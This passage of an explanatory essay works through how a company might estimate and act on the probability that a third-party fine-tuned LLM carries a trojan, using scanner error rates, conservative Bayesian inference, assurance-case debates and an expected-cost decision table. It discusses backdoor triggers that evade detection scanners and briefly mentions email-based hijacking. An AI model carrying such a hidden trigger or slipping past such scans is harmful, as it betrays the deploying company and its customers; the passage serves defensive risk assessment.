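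The short argument is also hard to refute, which is a weakness. The Harry Potter result doesn't contradict the scanner's AUC of 0.94, since nobody claimed that the benchmark contained topic triggers. A customer who reads the longer argument can ask why the company chose half for the resemblance step.

### Whether to give a number

People who assess safety-critical systems disagree about whether to put an overall probability on an argument like this. One approach, conservative Bayesian inference, comes from software reliability, where engineers judge systems such as nuclear reactor shutdown systems. Assessors who can't defend a complete prior distribution state only the parts they can defend. They then find the lowest posterior confidence that any prior consistent with those parts would give, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*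 (2022) describes.

This caution can greatly increase the amount of testing required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare it with an ordinary analysis that treats all failure rates as equally likely. There, software must handle 4,602 random demands without a failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. In one of their examples, the requirement rises to 46,861 demands if the assessor specifies only the probabilities of three broad ranges of the failure rate, taken from the ordinary analysis.

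To apply the method to the scanner, suppose the company is only 95% sure that β is at most 24%, and 95% sure that α is at most 21%. In the worst case, each error rate has a 95% chance of being at its bound and a 5% chance of being 100%. Then β is 0.95 × 24% + 5% = 28%, α is about 25%, and the ratio for a pass is 0.37. The 5% prior falls to 1.9% instead of 0.64%. The company still has to judge how sure it is of these bounds, and it can't be 95% sure that β is below 24% if it thinks topic triggers are plausible.

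Salako and Muhammad stress that an assumption is conservative only relative to a particular claim. For example, the 18% posterior after a flag assumes a high false alarm rate, which is cautious if the company is about to accuse the uploader of planting a trojan. If the company is about to deploy the model anyway, the cautious assumption is a low false alarm rate.

Salako and Muhammad also consider software that may have no faults, which is close to the company's situation. As the number of future demands grows, the worst-case probability of failure-free operation falls towards the lowest posterior probability that the software is fault-free. A trojan is a harder case because demands aren't random when an attacker chooses when to use the trigger. The company would therefore learn little from a year of normal operation, and its long-run confidence depends on the probability that there is no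 trojan.

Many practitioners would rather make a structured argument without an overall probability. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that these methods sometimes give implausible results and that their inventors usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports another concern, that an analyst who has worked out a level of confidence may then have to ask how far to trust it.

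There is also a mathematical objection. In a seven-part fragment of their cyberattack argument, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in every part, because all seven had to be true and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could reach such figures for parts that depend on judgement, and a full argument has many more parts.

This objection is weaker for the scan than for most safety arguments, whose conclusions lose all their support if one of the seven parts fails. If the scan is uninformative, the company is back at its prior, so doubts about the scan can't raise the posterior above it. Doubts about the prior itself have no such limit. With a 10% chance that the scanner can't detect any trojan that might be in this model, β becomes 0.9 × 12.2% + 10% = 21%, and the posterior rises from 0.64% to 1.1%.

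*Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour. In the company's calculation, an employee who wants to deploy the model can choose the 0.1% prior instead of the 5% prior and report a probability of a trojan one fiftieth as large. Reporting the prior next to the posterior makes this harder to hide. Measures of the weight of evidence, described by Barrett and colleagues, also help, and the simplest is the posterior minus the prior. For a pass at the measured rates, confidence that the model is clean rises from 95% to 99.4% with the higher prior, a gain of 4.4 points. With the lower prior it rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, a gain of only 0.09 points.

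According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, calculate probabilities only for arguments they have already judged sound. They attach little significance to the absolute values, and use the numbers to compare versions of an argument and decide where more work would help. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that an assessor can gain confidence by combining alternative arguments that share fewer assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach seems about right for the company's model. The 0.64% figure shouldn't be trusted much as a measurement, but the prior and the escape share would still matter more than another batch of benchmark models even with fairly large errors in the inputs.

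The effort of assessing confidence is a smaller problem here than in engineering generally. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that three quantitative methods would take 13 to 26 hours on an argument with about 350 elements, assuming five minutes to judge a piece of evidence and 30 seconds to decide how to combine claims. The company's argument has six steps, so the arithmetic is quick, but running a few hundred clean models through the scanner takes longer.

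Reese and colleagues, of the TrojAI team, write that organisations should always do a risk assessment before deploying a model and that no single safeguard is enough. They recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filters on inputs and outputs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. Bullwinkel and colleagues present their scanner as one layer among several. This advice would still be sound if every number above were wrong. But a risk assessment weighs how likely a harm is against how bad it would be, so it needs at least a rough probability. A company that deploys the model without stating a probability has still judged the risk of a trojan to be acceptable.

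### From the probability to a decision

Suppose that using the stranger's model would save the company $50,000 compared with fine-tuning its own. If the model has a trojan, the company expects to lose $5 million, a figure that already allows for the chance that the attacker never uses the trigger. These amounts are invented. With p as the probability of a trojan, deploying the model is worth it if

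(1−p) × $50,000 > p × $5,000,000

This holds when the odds of a trojan are below 1 to 100, so p has to be below about 1%.

| Prior | Scan result and assumptions | Posterior | Expected gain from deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pass, measured rates | 0.64% | $18,000 |
| 5% | Pass, half of trojans always escape | 2.9% | −$95,000 |
| 0.1% | Pass, half of trojans always escape | 0.056% | $47,000 |
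| 0.1% | Flag, α = 21% | 0.43% | $29,000 |
| 0.1% | Flag, α = 1% | 8.1% | −$358,000 |

Without a scan, the company should reject the suspicious model, given its 5% prior. A pass changes that decision only if fewer than about 8% of plausible trojans always escape the scan, which is hard to believe of an attacker who chose this company as a target. If the company thinks the share is higher, it will reject the model whatever the result, so there is no point in paying for the scan.

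For the ordinary upload, the company would deploy the model after a pass under any of these assumptions. In the fourth row, the calculation recommends deploying even a model that the scanner flagged, because that row sets the false-alarm rate α at 21%. A high α makes a flag weaker evidence of a trojan, so assuming one isn't cautious here. If α were below about 8.8%, the calculation would recommend against deploying a flagged model. To show with 95% confidence that α is that low, the company would need to scan 33 clean models without a false alarm, 20 more than Microsoft tested.

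In practice the company would first test the scanner's candidate trigger, using the original Llama model as a control. If the trigger works only in the fine-tuned model, the company can reject that model without knowing α. Repairing it would be a poor alternative, since Reese and colleagues call complete trojan removal an unsolved problem.

Deciding by expected gain suits a company that makes many decisions of this size. A more cautious rule would be better for a hospital, or for a company facing a loss that would bankrupt it. Salako and Muhammad say their approach accepts a system only if the worst-case probability is still acceptable. Under that rule, the company would reject the suspicious model even if every plausible trojan resembled the tested ones, because the conservative posterior was 1.9%.

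The company can also change the costs. Matsuoka points out that the damage an agent can do depends on its permissions, and that a model running on an isolated network can't send data out by itself. The company could let the model read only the record of the customer who sent the email, block its other network connections, and have a person approve any change to an account. If these controls cut the loss from a trojan to $500,000 and the saving to $30,000, the limit on p rises from 1% to 5.7%.

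The suspicious model is then acceptable after a pass even if half of plausible trojans always escape the scan, with an expected gain of about $15,000. Without a scan, it would be marginally acceptable, with an expected gain of about $3,500. After a flag, the probability that it has a trojan would be at least 10% under the assumptions in the first table, and the company should still reject it. The controls would also limit the damage from topic triggers, trojans whose makers had tested them against the scanner, and a malicious email that hijacks a clean model.
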